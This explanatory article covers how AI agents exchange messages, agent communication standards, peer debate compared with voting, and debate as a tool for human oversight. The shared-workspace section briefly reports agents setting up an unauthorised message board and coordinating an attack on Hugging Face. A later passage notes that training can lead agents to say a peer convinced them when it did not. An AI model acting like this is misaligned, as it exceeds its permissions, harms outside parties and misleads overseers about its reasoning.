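# Communication between AI assistants: debate, shared representations and joint reasoning

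## How AI systems send each other messages, and what a shared model is

A language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. An agent is a language model that works on a task, has its own instructions and can send and receive messages. It can often use tools such as a search engine. The term "agent" predates language models. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) define an AI agent as a computational entity that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts in pursuit of objectives, which also covers robot controllers and the rule-based programs of the 1990s. Today several agents often work on one job. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies split large assignments among different agents to finish sooner, according to The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* (2026).

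These agents send each other plans, results and objections, and such an exchange can produce a better-founded answer than its participants had separately. Suppose two assistants, A and B, are planning a morning's deliveries. A has a council notice that roadworks block Mill Bridge until noon, and B has a customer list showing that a shop across the river accepts parcels only before ten. If they share these facts, they can work out a route that neither could have justified alone. But if B drops its own plan merely because A's message sounded confident, the van may well be late. Both exchanges end in agreement, so agreement by itself is weak evidence that the assistants have reasoned together.

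### Reading a message and writing a reply

Suppose A's context, meaning all the text the model is given, ends with the words "Roadworks block Mill Bridge until noon. Which road should the van take?" A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Roadworks" may become "Road" and "works"). Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. The model replaces that number with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token on its own, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. In the upper layers, the hidden state for "Bridge" can reflect more than the word's dictionary meaning, such as the fact that this is Mill Bridge and that something blocks it.

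Attention, the step in each layer that lets a token draw on the tokens before it, makes this possible. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It multiplies the token's query with the key of each token so far, turns the products into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. Since no token draws on later ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the program can store them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) describes the cache as holding one entry per layer for each position in the text.

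*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of communication between models, divides text generation into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, stores keys and values in a cache, and produces the first token of its reply. In decode, it adds one token at a time. At each step it turns the latest hidden state into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. For example, "Station" might get 0.55 and "Ring" 0.40. The program draws one token, perhaps "Station", adds it to the text, and repeats the step, which now yields "Road". The words already in the text affect what the model writes next only through the accumulated keys and values, and *Agent Primitives* (2026) relies on this.

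Now A sends "Station Road" to B. B's software turns the message back into tokens and B's model starts again from the embeddings, without A's internal representations, as *KVMARK* (2026) points out. B doesn't receive the 0.40 for the ring road, or anything else that Liu lists as present in a hidden state but absent from a single chosen token, such as the sender's uncertainty and the weight it gave to different parts of its context. Liu estimates that one token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. This comparison overstates the hidden state's advantage, because it measures storage and not information that a receiver could use. Messages also contain many tokens, and 300 of them can carry about 4,500 bits, which is enough to add that the ring road is nearly as good.

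In principle, communicating through text need not lose any information. If B runs the same model as A and receives every token that A read and wrote, in the same order, B can recompute the same cache, and the only drawback is the extra time. Information is lost because agents leave out much of that text. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), an audit of what models gain from each other's messages, includes a condition called "full text", but even this passes on only the answer and the reasons that the sender writes after its thinking segment (the working-out that comes before a reply). In the delivery example, B also doesn't receive the council's notice unless A quotes it.

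Some recent systems therefore pass hidden states or the cache itself, which is called latent communication. Text still has an advantage that Liu calls decisive, which is that people can read it for debugging and safety review.

### Who writes to whom

A diagram can show a group of agents as points and the messages between them as arrows. Five arrangements recur in the experiments, and the delivery problem can illustrate all of them.

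In the simplest arrangement, the agents don't exchange messages. Five agents plan the route separately, and a program picks the most common answer. This majority vote is easy to organise, and it provides a baseline for judging more elaborate methods, such as whether discussion between the agents improves the result.

In peer debate, the five agents also begin separately, but each then reads the others' routes and reasons before answering again. The debate usually ends with a vote.

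A lead agent with helpers divides the labour instead. The lead might ask one helper for road closures and another for delivery times, then plan the route from their answers. A helper may see only the part of the problem that the lead describes to it, so a poor description can spoil otherwise sound work.

In a pipeline, each agent passes its output to the next. In Liu's example, a planner proposes a strategy, a critic replies to it and a coder edits the plan.

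A shared workspace is a file, message board, database or other object that every agent can read and change. It replaces some or all of the direct messages between agents. In July 2026, large groups of OpenAI agents set up a message board without permission and used it in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Agents there told one another to "hold" or "go" to avoid interfering with each other, according to The Indian Express.

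Real systems mix these. In *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025) instead classify messages by how many agents send and receive them: one agent asks another, one publishes to many subscribers, one collects from many, or a group talks among itself. A lead agent with helpers needs the one-to-one and collecting patterns, while peer debate needs the group pattern.

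### Standards for messages

Programs from different makers can only do any of this if they agree on a message format. The first serious attempt at one was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort that the American defence research agency DARPA started in about 1990. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) gives a sample in which an agent named joe asks a stock server for the price of an IBM share. The message opens with its type, "ask-one", which means that it requests a single answer. It then gives the sender, the receiver, the question, the formal language of the question, and the name of an ontology, which is a list of terms with definitions and rules that relate them. The server replies with a "tell" message that gives the price as 14.

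KQML's designers kept a message's content separate from information about the message, such as its type. According to *The KQML Language*, every implementation ignored the content except to find where it began and ended. The message types, however, acquired precise definitions. In one version that Labrou and colleagues set out, A may "tell" B something only if A believes it and knows that B wants to know about it, and a successful "tell" leaves B knowing that A believes it. A therefore could not use "tell" to warn B about Mill Bridge unless B had shown an interest, though the paper suggests a separate "proactive-tell" for such cases. Even after a successful "tell", B would know only what A believes about the bridge, not whether it is true.

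The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, followed with a similar language, FIPA-ACL. Its message specification (FIPA, 2000) lists thirteen fields, of which only the message type is compulsory. An agent that cannot process part of a message can reply "not-understood". This helps when the agent doesn't recognise a term, but an agent that misinterprets a term it recognises has no reason to send this reply.

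Designers in the 1990s recognized that two programs can use the same language but mean different things by it. In *KQML as an agent communication language*, Finin, Labrou and Mayfield (1995) imagine a physicist and a car enthusiast talking about "fast" cars, who both speak English but mean different things by velocity. They argue that translating between formats is not enough, because every body of knowledge rests on unstated assumptions, which two programs must also share. The ontology field was meant to solve this problem. However, FIPA allows senders to omit it where the agents already share an understanding of the terms, and Fleming and colleagues object that it was only a label, with no procedure for reconciling two different ontologies.

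Two newer standards dominate current discussion. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, and Google published Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025. MCP covers how an agent uses a tool or data source, while A2A covers how one agent delegates work to another (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Under A2A, the delegating agent sees a card describing what the other agent offers, a task identifier, the stages the task goes through and the finished result, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* presents this opacity as a strength because agents can collaborate without sharing memory, tools or context. The current draft of the MCP specification requires every request to contain all the information needed to process it, and forbids the receiving server to infer anything from earlier requests.

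*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts FIPA-ACL, whose rich formal meaning tied it to special platforms, with the new standards, whose light formats travel over the ordinary web and leave a language model to work out what a description means. Yuan and colleagues examined 18 protocols and found that they handle delivery and format well but do little to clarify a request or check that both sides understood it the same way. Their example is "Book a flight to Springfield". A protocol can deliver that sentence intact and confirm that it is well formed, yet have no step for the receiver to ask which Springfield is meant.

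In a revised version of their paper, Fleming and colleagues tested how much the missing step matters, using two models released in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4. The models received open questions from one public dataset and flight bookings from another, many of them ambiguous or incomplete. The model had to guess in one condition and could ask for clarification in its own words in another. In a third, it checked the request against a schema, a formal list of the details required and their possible values, and asked about anything unresolved. On bookings where the customer had not settled the airline, Sonnet got 0% right by guessing, 67% by asking in its own words and 72% with the schema. Gemma got 16%, 75% and 88%. The gains on ambiguous open questions were smaller (35%, 44% and 52% for Sonnet).

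The authors then hid the list of possible values to see what the schema contributed. This made no difference for bookings, since a model can notice a missing airline without a list of airlines. For open questions, Sonnet's score fell from 51% to 35%, close to the 33% it got by guessing on the same sample, so the extra round of questions helped very little without the candidate readings in view. The test was also easier than real use, because a program with the right answer replied to every query, and real correspondents would be less reliable. Still, the bookings show that some errors occur because the receiver lacks a fact that someone else has, however well it reasons, and a message can supply that fact.

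Agents also misread messages in ordinary use. At a dinner in New York in 2026, 14 personal agents joined a chatroom while their owners ate. The opening message invited each agent to state an "ask", meaning a request for help, but some posted a question instead, The Indian Express reports.

### Three senses of "shared model"

People who want agents to understand each other often say that the agents need a shared model. A shared model is a representation of some part of the world, such as the roads in the delivery example, that two or more agents use. This is different from running on the same language model. Even if A and B were copies of one program, identical in every number fixed during training, only A would have the council's notice in its context. The phrase "shared model" covers three different things.

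A message can be an internal state. A gives B the keys and values it computed while reading the notice, and B continues as if it had read the notice itself. This is simplest when both run the same language model, and *Agent Primitives* restricts its experiments to that case. People can't read the notice's words, such as "Mill Bridge", in this cache of keys and values.

A shared model can also be an explicit object, such as a road map in a file that both assistants consult and correct. In *G2CP* (2026), all agents work on a single graph, a network of items and the links between them. The builders decide which names refer to the same item once, when they construct the graph, and messages then point to that item by its identifier. If A writes "Mill Bridge" and B writes "the river crossing", both names lead to one entry. Plans, programs and proofs are also explicit objects, and a person or a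 checking program can inspect them.

Finally, a shared model can mean a common stock of facts. A and B both believe that roadworks block the bridge until noon, and each believes that the other knows this too. The psychologist Herbert Clark calls this common ground, a term Yuan and colleagues borrow as a standard for agents. The second condition matters. Suppose both assistants have read the notice and each has a van to send, but neither expects the other to know about the roadworks. Each may then choose Station Road, assuming the other van will be stuck at the bridge, and the two vans meet in the same narrow street.

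An exchange can achieve one of these without the others. A and B may edit the same map while A takes "blocked" to apply to all traffic and B takes it to apply only to lorries. They then share the map but not the facts it was meant to record. What they share can also be false. If the council finished early and reopened the bridge yesterday, A and B can share the map, the cache and the belief, and still send the van the long way round.

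## Debate compared with voting

Five agents that have each planned the van's route can vote immediately or hold a peer debate first. The debate takes extra time and money, so it is only worth having if it does better than the immediate vote. In most of the comparisons below, which used small models, it did no better, and there is a mathematical argument for why. But the argument relies on assumptions that real agents may not satisfy, and researchers have begun to design debates that violate them.

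### How peer debate works

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that many later systems build on. The agents are copies of one model. After they give their first answers, a program pastes the other agents' replies into each agent's context, with an instruction to use them as additional information and give an updated answer. This step can repeat for any number of rounds. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds of debate, on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

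In one of their examples, agents have to work out how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent guessed at the number of rubies by trial and error and arrived at 225 gems. The second subtracted 35 from 175 to get 140 rubies, doubled that for the emeralds, and got the correct total, 595. After reading this, the first agent accepted the 140 rubies but still miscounted the emeralds and answered 560, reaching 595 only in the following round.

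On 100 arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67% right, a vote among three agents got 69%, and a debate got 82%. On 100 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, the scores were 77%, 81% and 85%. With so few questions, the gap between voting and debate on GSM8K is too small to show that debate is better.

In one debate between ChatGPT and Google's Bard, both first answers were wrong. The problem was to find how long Carla would take to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute if, 40% of the way through, her computer spent 20 minutes restarting and she had to begin the download again. The answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. ChatGPT said 120, because it counted only the remaining 120 GB after the restart. Bard said 100, but its working correctly gave 100 minutes as the time to download the whole file. ChatGPT then used that figure in its own calculation and got 160. A vote on the first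 answers could not have produced 160, because neither agent had proposed it. This single example can't rule out that ChatGPT would have found its mistake on a second attempt without Bard. Over 20 such problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone 14, and the two in debate 17.

Du and colleagues also found that agents sometimes settled on a false answer and confidently affirmed it. The agents agreed with each other rather readily, and prompts that made them less ready to agree led to longer debates and better final answers.

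Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, built more conflict into the procedure. They had found that a model reviewing its own answer tends to keep that answer even when it is wrong, a problem they called degeneration of thought. In their version, one agent answers, a prompt tells a second to disagree, and a third decides after each round whether the debate has produced a solution. If the debate reaches its round limit first, the third agent extracts an answer from the transcript.

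One test of debate used 200 questions whose obvious answer is usually wrong. One question asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The obvious answer is three, but the correct answer is four because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn. GPT-3.5 got 26% of the questions right when it answered directly, 29.5% with voting and 37% with debate. One would expect debate to have an advantage on questions like these, because voting picks the wrong answer if most independent attempts make the same mistake.

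### Debate before a judge

"Debate" has an older meaning in AI safety. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game in which two AI systems argue in front of a human, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. While peer debate is meant to improve the agents' own answer, this game is meant to help a judge who couldn't assess the answer alone, such as a person supervising a system more capable than they are.

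"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point on which the argument ends, and doesn't need to know everything about either place. Alice would lose if she switched to Hawaii halfway through, whereas the purpose of peer debate is for participants to change their minds when they have good reason to.

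The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues think should be tested in each setting. They support it with an analogy from the theory of computation, in which the human judge is replaced by a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play perfectly, this program can judge the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, even if solving it would take exponentially long.

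For example, suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many prime numbers lie below a very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. She then divides that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. It is a strong assumption that both debaters play perfectly. In a first experiment, a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels was right 59.4% of the time without competing agents and 88.9% with them.

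Tests of debate in ordinary language usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments from 2023 and 2024 found judges less accurate with the adviser than with a debate. This comparison is a weak test of debate because such an adviser can make judges less accurate than they were alone, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes criticism of the comparison. A better test compares judges' accuracy before and after the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 went from 63.2% to 70.1% correct after a debate, and from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing one adviser.

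Results with AI judges are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate outperformed consultancy in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, on code and logic tasks. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. In one setting of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance (p = 0.068). Cooperation may suit some judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when the two advisers worked through their disagreement together, while stronger judges did slightly better with a debate.

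All of this concerns what a judge learns by listening. Whether the debaters themselves arrive at better answers needs a different test.

### Testing peer debate against a vote

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five published debate systems on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They compared each system with a single agent prompted to think step by step, which gave 36 comparisons per system. Du's procedure won 5, tied 16 and lost 15. Liang's won none and lost 28.

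In 34 of 45 comparisons using GPT-4o-mini, the debate systems beat a single agent that was not told to reason before answering. Several of the original papers had used that kind of baseline or tested on few datasets, which may help explain their successes. But with the same model, a vote among step-by-step answers beat Du's procedure on six of the seven benchmarks where voting was possible. A shorter version of the study, *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, counted how often each method changed a single agent's answer for better or worse. Voting corrected many wrong answers and made few right ones wrong, while the debate systems often made right answers wrong.

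Voting was not possible on the two programming benchmarks because it needs matching answers, and many different programs can be correct. With GPT-4o-mini, the debate system AgentVerse solved 85.6% of the problems on one of them, compared with 78.0% for the step-by-step agent. But AgentVerse also runs the code and checks the result, which gives it evidence that discussion alone doesn't provide.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of collecting several answers in a peer debate from the effect of discussing them. They gave questions from seven benchmarks to five agents, all copies of one model, and took a vote on the first answers. They also let the agents debate for two, three or five rounds before voting. In some debates each agent read all the others' replies, in some it read only a few, and in some a central agent combined the replies.

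With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, voting alone averaged 76.9%, the best debate 73.8% and a single agent 72.0%. The best debate was the one in which everyone read everyone for two rounds:

| Benchmark (number of questions) | One agent | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100) | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% |
| GSM8K school maths (300) | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Professional medicine (272) | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
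| Formal logic (126) | 49.0% | 55.6% | 54.0% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues (300) | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (300) | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| HH-RLHF, choosing the more helpful or harmless reply (300) | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.7% |
| Average | 72.0% | 73.8% | 76.9% |

Voting's higher average is misleading because its whole lead comes from the two mathematical benchmarks. On the other five, debate won four and tied one, though sometimes by very little (two questions in formal logic). Without the arithmetic problems, debate would average 73.4% and voting 73.2%. Voting had a clearer advantage with Llama 3.1 8B, where it beat the best debate on six of the seven benchmarks and averaged 72.4% to debate's 69.9%. Longer debates mostly did worse. When all the agents read one another's responses for five rounds, Qwen's average fell to 70.5%, below that of an agent working alone.

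Choi and colleagues found that whether voting or debate scores higher can depend on how answers are extracted. A program has to find the final answer in each agent's reply, and it sometimes misses a correct one, so they told agents to write the answer in a fixed format. Qwen then scored 94.0% on GSM8K with voting and 88.7% with debate. With the extraction method from Du's work, it scored 67.0% with voting and 75.3% with debate. Some of the early evidence for debate may therefore reflect how well a program could read the answers.

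The strongest model in their study was GPT-4, which they ran with three agents on four benchmarks. After one round of debate, debate and voting were never more than one percentage point apart. Voting doesn't always beat debate with small models either. In *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), ordinary debate averaged higher than voting for two models (by 2.9 and 0.4 points) and lower for two others (by 7.1 and 1.1 points).

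### Why discussion might add nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They describe an agent's belief about a question as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a belief of 3/5, or 0.6, in the right answer, and gives that answer 60% of the time. Counts of 30 and 20 would express the same belief held more firmly, because new evidence would shift it less. (Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution and then draws its answer from those.)

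When an agent reads the answers from the previous round, it adds one to the matching count for each answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, gives this update because the agent treats every answer as equally good evidence.

The main version of the argument also assumes that the agents are identical. They start with the same counts and all read the same answers, including their own.

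Now take five agents with counts of 3 and 2. Each has a 0.6 chance of answering correctly, so on average the five give three right answers and two wrong ones. Adding these to the counts makes 6 and 4, and the belief is 6/10, exactly where it started. A particular round can of course go either way. If all five happen to be right, the counts become 8 and 2 and belief rises to 0.8. If only one is right, they become 4 and 6 and belief falls to 0.4. Weighted by how likely they are, the rises and falls cancel out. In general, if p is the belief in the right answer, S the sum of the counts and N the number of answers read, the expected new belief is

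(pS + pN) / (S + N) = p.

The same calculation applies to every later round, so in this model the expected belief is still 0.6 after a hundred rounds. A quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale.

Voting, by contrast, improves accuracy immediately. If five agents answer independently and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 68% of the time. As more agents are added, this figure approaches 100%.

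This doesn't quite settle the matter, because the theorem is about one agent's belief and peer debate also ends in a vote. But the example is small enough to work out in full. After one round, the five agents share a new belief between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the first answers. A vote on their second answers is right 66.7% of the time, against 68.3% for a vote on the first ones. Discussion slightly lowers accuracy because all five agents have taken in the same evidence, so if the first answers were unlucky, they all lean toward the wrong answer together.

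### Where the assumptions fail

Voting depends on the right answer being more likely than any other single answer. Suppose each agent is right only 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. A vote of five agents is then right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one agent. Liang's trick questions are probably often of this kind. In the counting model, debate doesn't help in such cases, because it leaves the expected belief at 0.4.

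The more serious problem is that the counts include only the agents' answers. In the gem problem, the second agent's reply contained a subtraction that any reader could check. In the counting model, this reply has no more influence than the bare number 595, or than the 225 that the other agent had guessed. If agents can tell a sound calculation from a bad one, right answers will move them more than wrong ones, and the expected belief in the right answer will rise. The theorem therefore describes agents that respond to each other's answers but not to each other's reasons, and it doesn't establish whether real agents behave this way. More capable models may be better at recognising a good reason. The models in the peer debates described here date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much better at mathematics, so these scores may not carry over to them.

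Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds, and they describe the results as essentially flat. This is fair for several benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, where Qwen's accuracy went from 79.0% to 78.7%. On formal logic, however, it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The measurements also seem to start after the first exchange of answers, since Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic is 54% in round one, while single agents got 81%. If so, the largest change was a drop in accuracy that came before the first measurement.

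A martingale doesn't drift up or down on average, so the theory doesn't explain why discussion made the results worse in some of these debates. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) attributes such losses to agents that can't resist persuasive but incorrect reasoning.

Relaxing the assumption that the agents are identical and all read one another has a limited effect. Choi and colleagues show that the condition for the theorem can fail when each agent reads only its neighbours in a line or ring. But when they ran the next round of such a sparse debate five times, average accuracy on formal logic hardly changed (from 36.3% to 38.6% in one case, and from 45.1% to 44.6% in another). They also prove that if the agents start with different beliefs, the group's pooled belief is still a martingale, provided that all the agents read one another and hold their beliefs equally firmly. Different starting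 beliefs alone therefore don't make the group tend to move towards the truth.

Some mixed teams have nevertheless done well. In *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, three copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 75.0% on a general knowledge benchmark after debating, three copies of Llama 3.1 70B scored 84.2%, and a team of one GPT and two Llamas scored 88.2%. Other mixtures did worse than GPT alone. These results compare the mixed team with other debating teams, but not with a vote among the same three models. A vote might also have benefited from the mix if the models make different mistakes.

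Making right answers count for more would push debate toward them. Choi and colleagues tried an extreme version, in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, Qwen scored 68.3% on formal logic instead of 50.0%. This method isn't usable in practice because it needs an answer key. The result also exaggerates the benefit of discussion, because an agent that can keep guessing until it is right will do well on multiple-choice questions without any help. In a practical substitute, agents could keep an answer that matched the previous round's majority. This averaged 75.2% over the seven benchmarks after five rounds, better than ordinary debate but below the plain vote's 76.9%.

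### Adding confidence and variety

An agent's own confidence could replace the answer key if the agent is usually more confident when it is right. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer. In the paper's mathematical version, an agent reading another's answer adds this confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1, to its counts instead of adding one.

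If the agents in the earlier example, with counts of 3 and 2, give right answers with a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones with 0.5, then three right answers and two wrong ones add 2.7 to the first count and 1.0 to the second. Belief in the right answer rises from 3/5 to 5.7/8.7, or about 0.66. The average over all the ways the five answers could turn out is 0.65. With equal confidence in right and wrong answers, this average would stay at 0.6, and if the agents were more confident when wrong, it would fall. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that when confidence goes with correctness, expected belief in the right answer never falls and sometimes rises. The result depends heavily on that condition, which may not hold because language models often sound sure of themselves when they are wrong.

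They therefore trained the agents in two steps. The first rewarded high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. The second put agents in debates and also rewarded them for correct final answers, so they would learn to use the confidence other agents expressed.

Their other change was to the start of the debate and needed no training. The program collected ten responses instead of five, then chose five to start with that included as many different answers as possible. This raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

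Zhu and colleagues prove that such variety helps if a debate with more distinct starting answers is more likely to succeed, but that isn't guaranteed. Suppose that six of the ten answers are right and the other four are wrong in four different ways. The most varied set of five contains one right answer and four wrong ones, so agents that only counted answers would do worse than with a random set. The agents have to recognise the right answer when only one of them holds it, and the results suggest that they often don't. With varied starting answers and no training, Qwen scored 92.0% on GSM8K, against 90.8% for the vote, and 74.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 76.4% for the vote. These differences are small compared with the 12-point rise in the share of debates that had a right answer available.

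The two changes together did better, beating the vote for both models on all eight sets of questions, though some margins were tiny. Qwen's score rose from 54.8% to 61.9% on formal logic, and Llama's rose from 29.0% to 35.2% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions that the training had not included. Debate without either change scored 57.1% and 31.6% on the same tests.

This is good evidence that a debate can be better than a simple vote, but less clear evidence that the discussion is the reason. The vote used five answers from a model without extra training, while the improved debate used ten answers from a model with it. The main results also don't compare the debate with a confidence-weighted vote taken by the trained agents before any discussion.

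Nguyen and colleagues developed a method that uses disagreement between agents and needs no training. Before each round, another model picks the replies that disagree most with each other and with the current majority, and the agents read only those replies. The agents also see the latest vote and a measure of how uncertain each reply was. This method had the highest average score of those tested on all four models, 1.1 to 5.9 points above voting.

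In Zhu's training, the agents learned to ignore each other and just output an answer. To stop this, the researchers rewarded words that suggest engagement, such as "I agree", "convinced" and "skeptical". This matters for interpreting any debate, because such training encourages an agent to write that a peer convinced it, whether or not the peer's argument affected its answer.

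## Whether debaters change their positions, and for what reasons

Suppose B plans to send the van over Mill Bridge, and A tells it to use Station Road. B can say that it disagrees, or argue against A's route, perhaps because Station Road is slow on market days. It can also change its answer, either for a good reason, such as a council notice that A has quoted, or only because A sounded sure or someone asked the question twice. A transcript shows what B said, what it argued and whether its answer changed, but it doesn't show why, because the new answer would look the same in each case.

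### Changing what one says and changing one's answer

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) measured these things separately in debates on 50 survey questions, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Committees of two or three members held the debates. Some were made up of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some of different GPT-5.6 models, and some combined Terra with models from two other developers, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

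Every member first chose one of the survey's options and wrote a paragraph defending it. At each turn, a member replied to one message from a peer, reported how much it agreed with that message, and stated its current option and position. Its peers saw only the reply. Qian also varied the tone from turn to turn, instructing members to look for common ground and concede points readily on friendly turns, and to look for weaknesses and agree only if convinced after trying hard to refute the other side on hostile turns. Neutral turns had no such instruction.

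Tone had a large effect on what members said. Depending on the committee, they reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Even hostile members rarely reported strong disagreement, which appeared in only 9 of all 7,797 replies. Hostile copies of Terra mostly reported qualified agreement, while in two-member debates between different developers' models, 43.7% of hostile replies leaned towards disagreement. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the text of a sample of replies without seeing the members' reports or instructions, and its ratings matched the reports in 81.8% to 92.2% of cases.

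Members ended with the option they started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. In the debate about university education, for example, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with the statement. Terra, instructed to be hostile, attacked two of Inkling's reasons, including the claim that a university education is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections and rewrote its reasons, but had no cause to change its answer.

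Members who changed their option had usually conceded a peer's objection first. When a peer leaned towards disagreement and the member then strongly agreed with the objection, the member switched every time in the all-GPT committees and 55% of the time in the mixed ones, though each figure is based on 20 turns or fewer. In one such case, the question was whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Terra chose "not a moral issue", because an orientation isn't something to approve or condemn. Inkling replied that most people would take the survey to be about real relationships, so Terra's option might look like a refusal to answer. Terra found this persuasive and switched to "morally acceptable".

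Inkling had supplied a consideration that was missing from Terra's reasoning. Qian suggests that this seldom happens when all members work from the same prompt and knowledge, and that designers should give agents different information instead of ordering them to disagree. The study tested only the order to disagree. In 300 cases, Qian privately told one member to oppose the conclusion of the message it was answering. The member that received this reply leaned towards disagreement in 76.0% of cases and changed its option in 7.7%, compared with 25.7% and 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

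These figures don't show that the members were unreasonable. Many of them agreed from the start and so had no reason to change their positions, and on a question of opinion an agent can hear a fair objection and still keep its view.

### Separating an argument from its surroundings

An agent's answer may also shift simply because its context has grown longer, regardless of what was added. To control for this, Qian gave Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling two versions of the same debate, one ending with the peer's real reply and the other with a sentence about the moderator noting the time, repeated until it was about as long as the reply. Each model then rated its own earlier position from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Since everything else was the same, any difference between the ratings comes from the reply itself.

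When the peer and the member had both leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the real argument. When both had strongly agreed, the two ratings were almost the same, at 6.84 and 6.86. So the argument had an effect, but it mostly moved Qwen from complete agreement with its earlier text to slightly weaker agreement. Inkling's rating barely fell, from 6.97 to 6.84. The control can't show whether the argument was good, because a bad objection might have lowered the ratings just as much.

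In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o multiple-choice exam questions and kept 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again in three separate conditions: seeing nothing from the other copies, seeing only their answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasons.

When agents were asked again without seeing peers' responses, 37% of their answers changed. In a simple comparison of answers before and after a debate, those changes would have looked like effects of the discussion. Of the answers that stayed the same on re-asking, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw peers' answers without their reasons. These switches corrected 349 errors, introduced 295 new ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another 316 times. Another 487 answers changed only when the agent also saw the reasons; 146 of these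 changes were corrections and 166 were new errors. Individual accuracy on these questions was higher with peers' reasons (45.9%) than with re-asking alone (42.2%). But a majority vote over the full set of 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time either way, and sharing reasons used 57% more tokens.

GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on how many of its peers were right. When the researchers made up the answers of four peers, GPT-4o was right 14.0% of the time if one peer was right, 61.2% if two were and 89.2% if three were. This looks much like the counting that the martingale theorem assumes.

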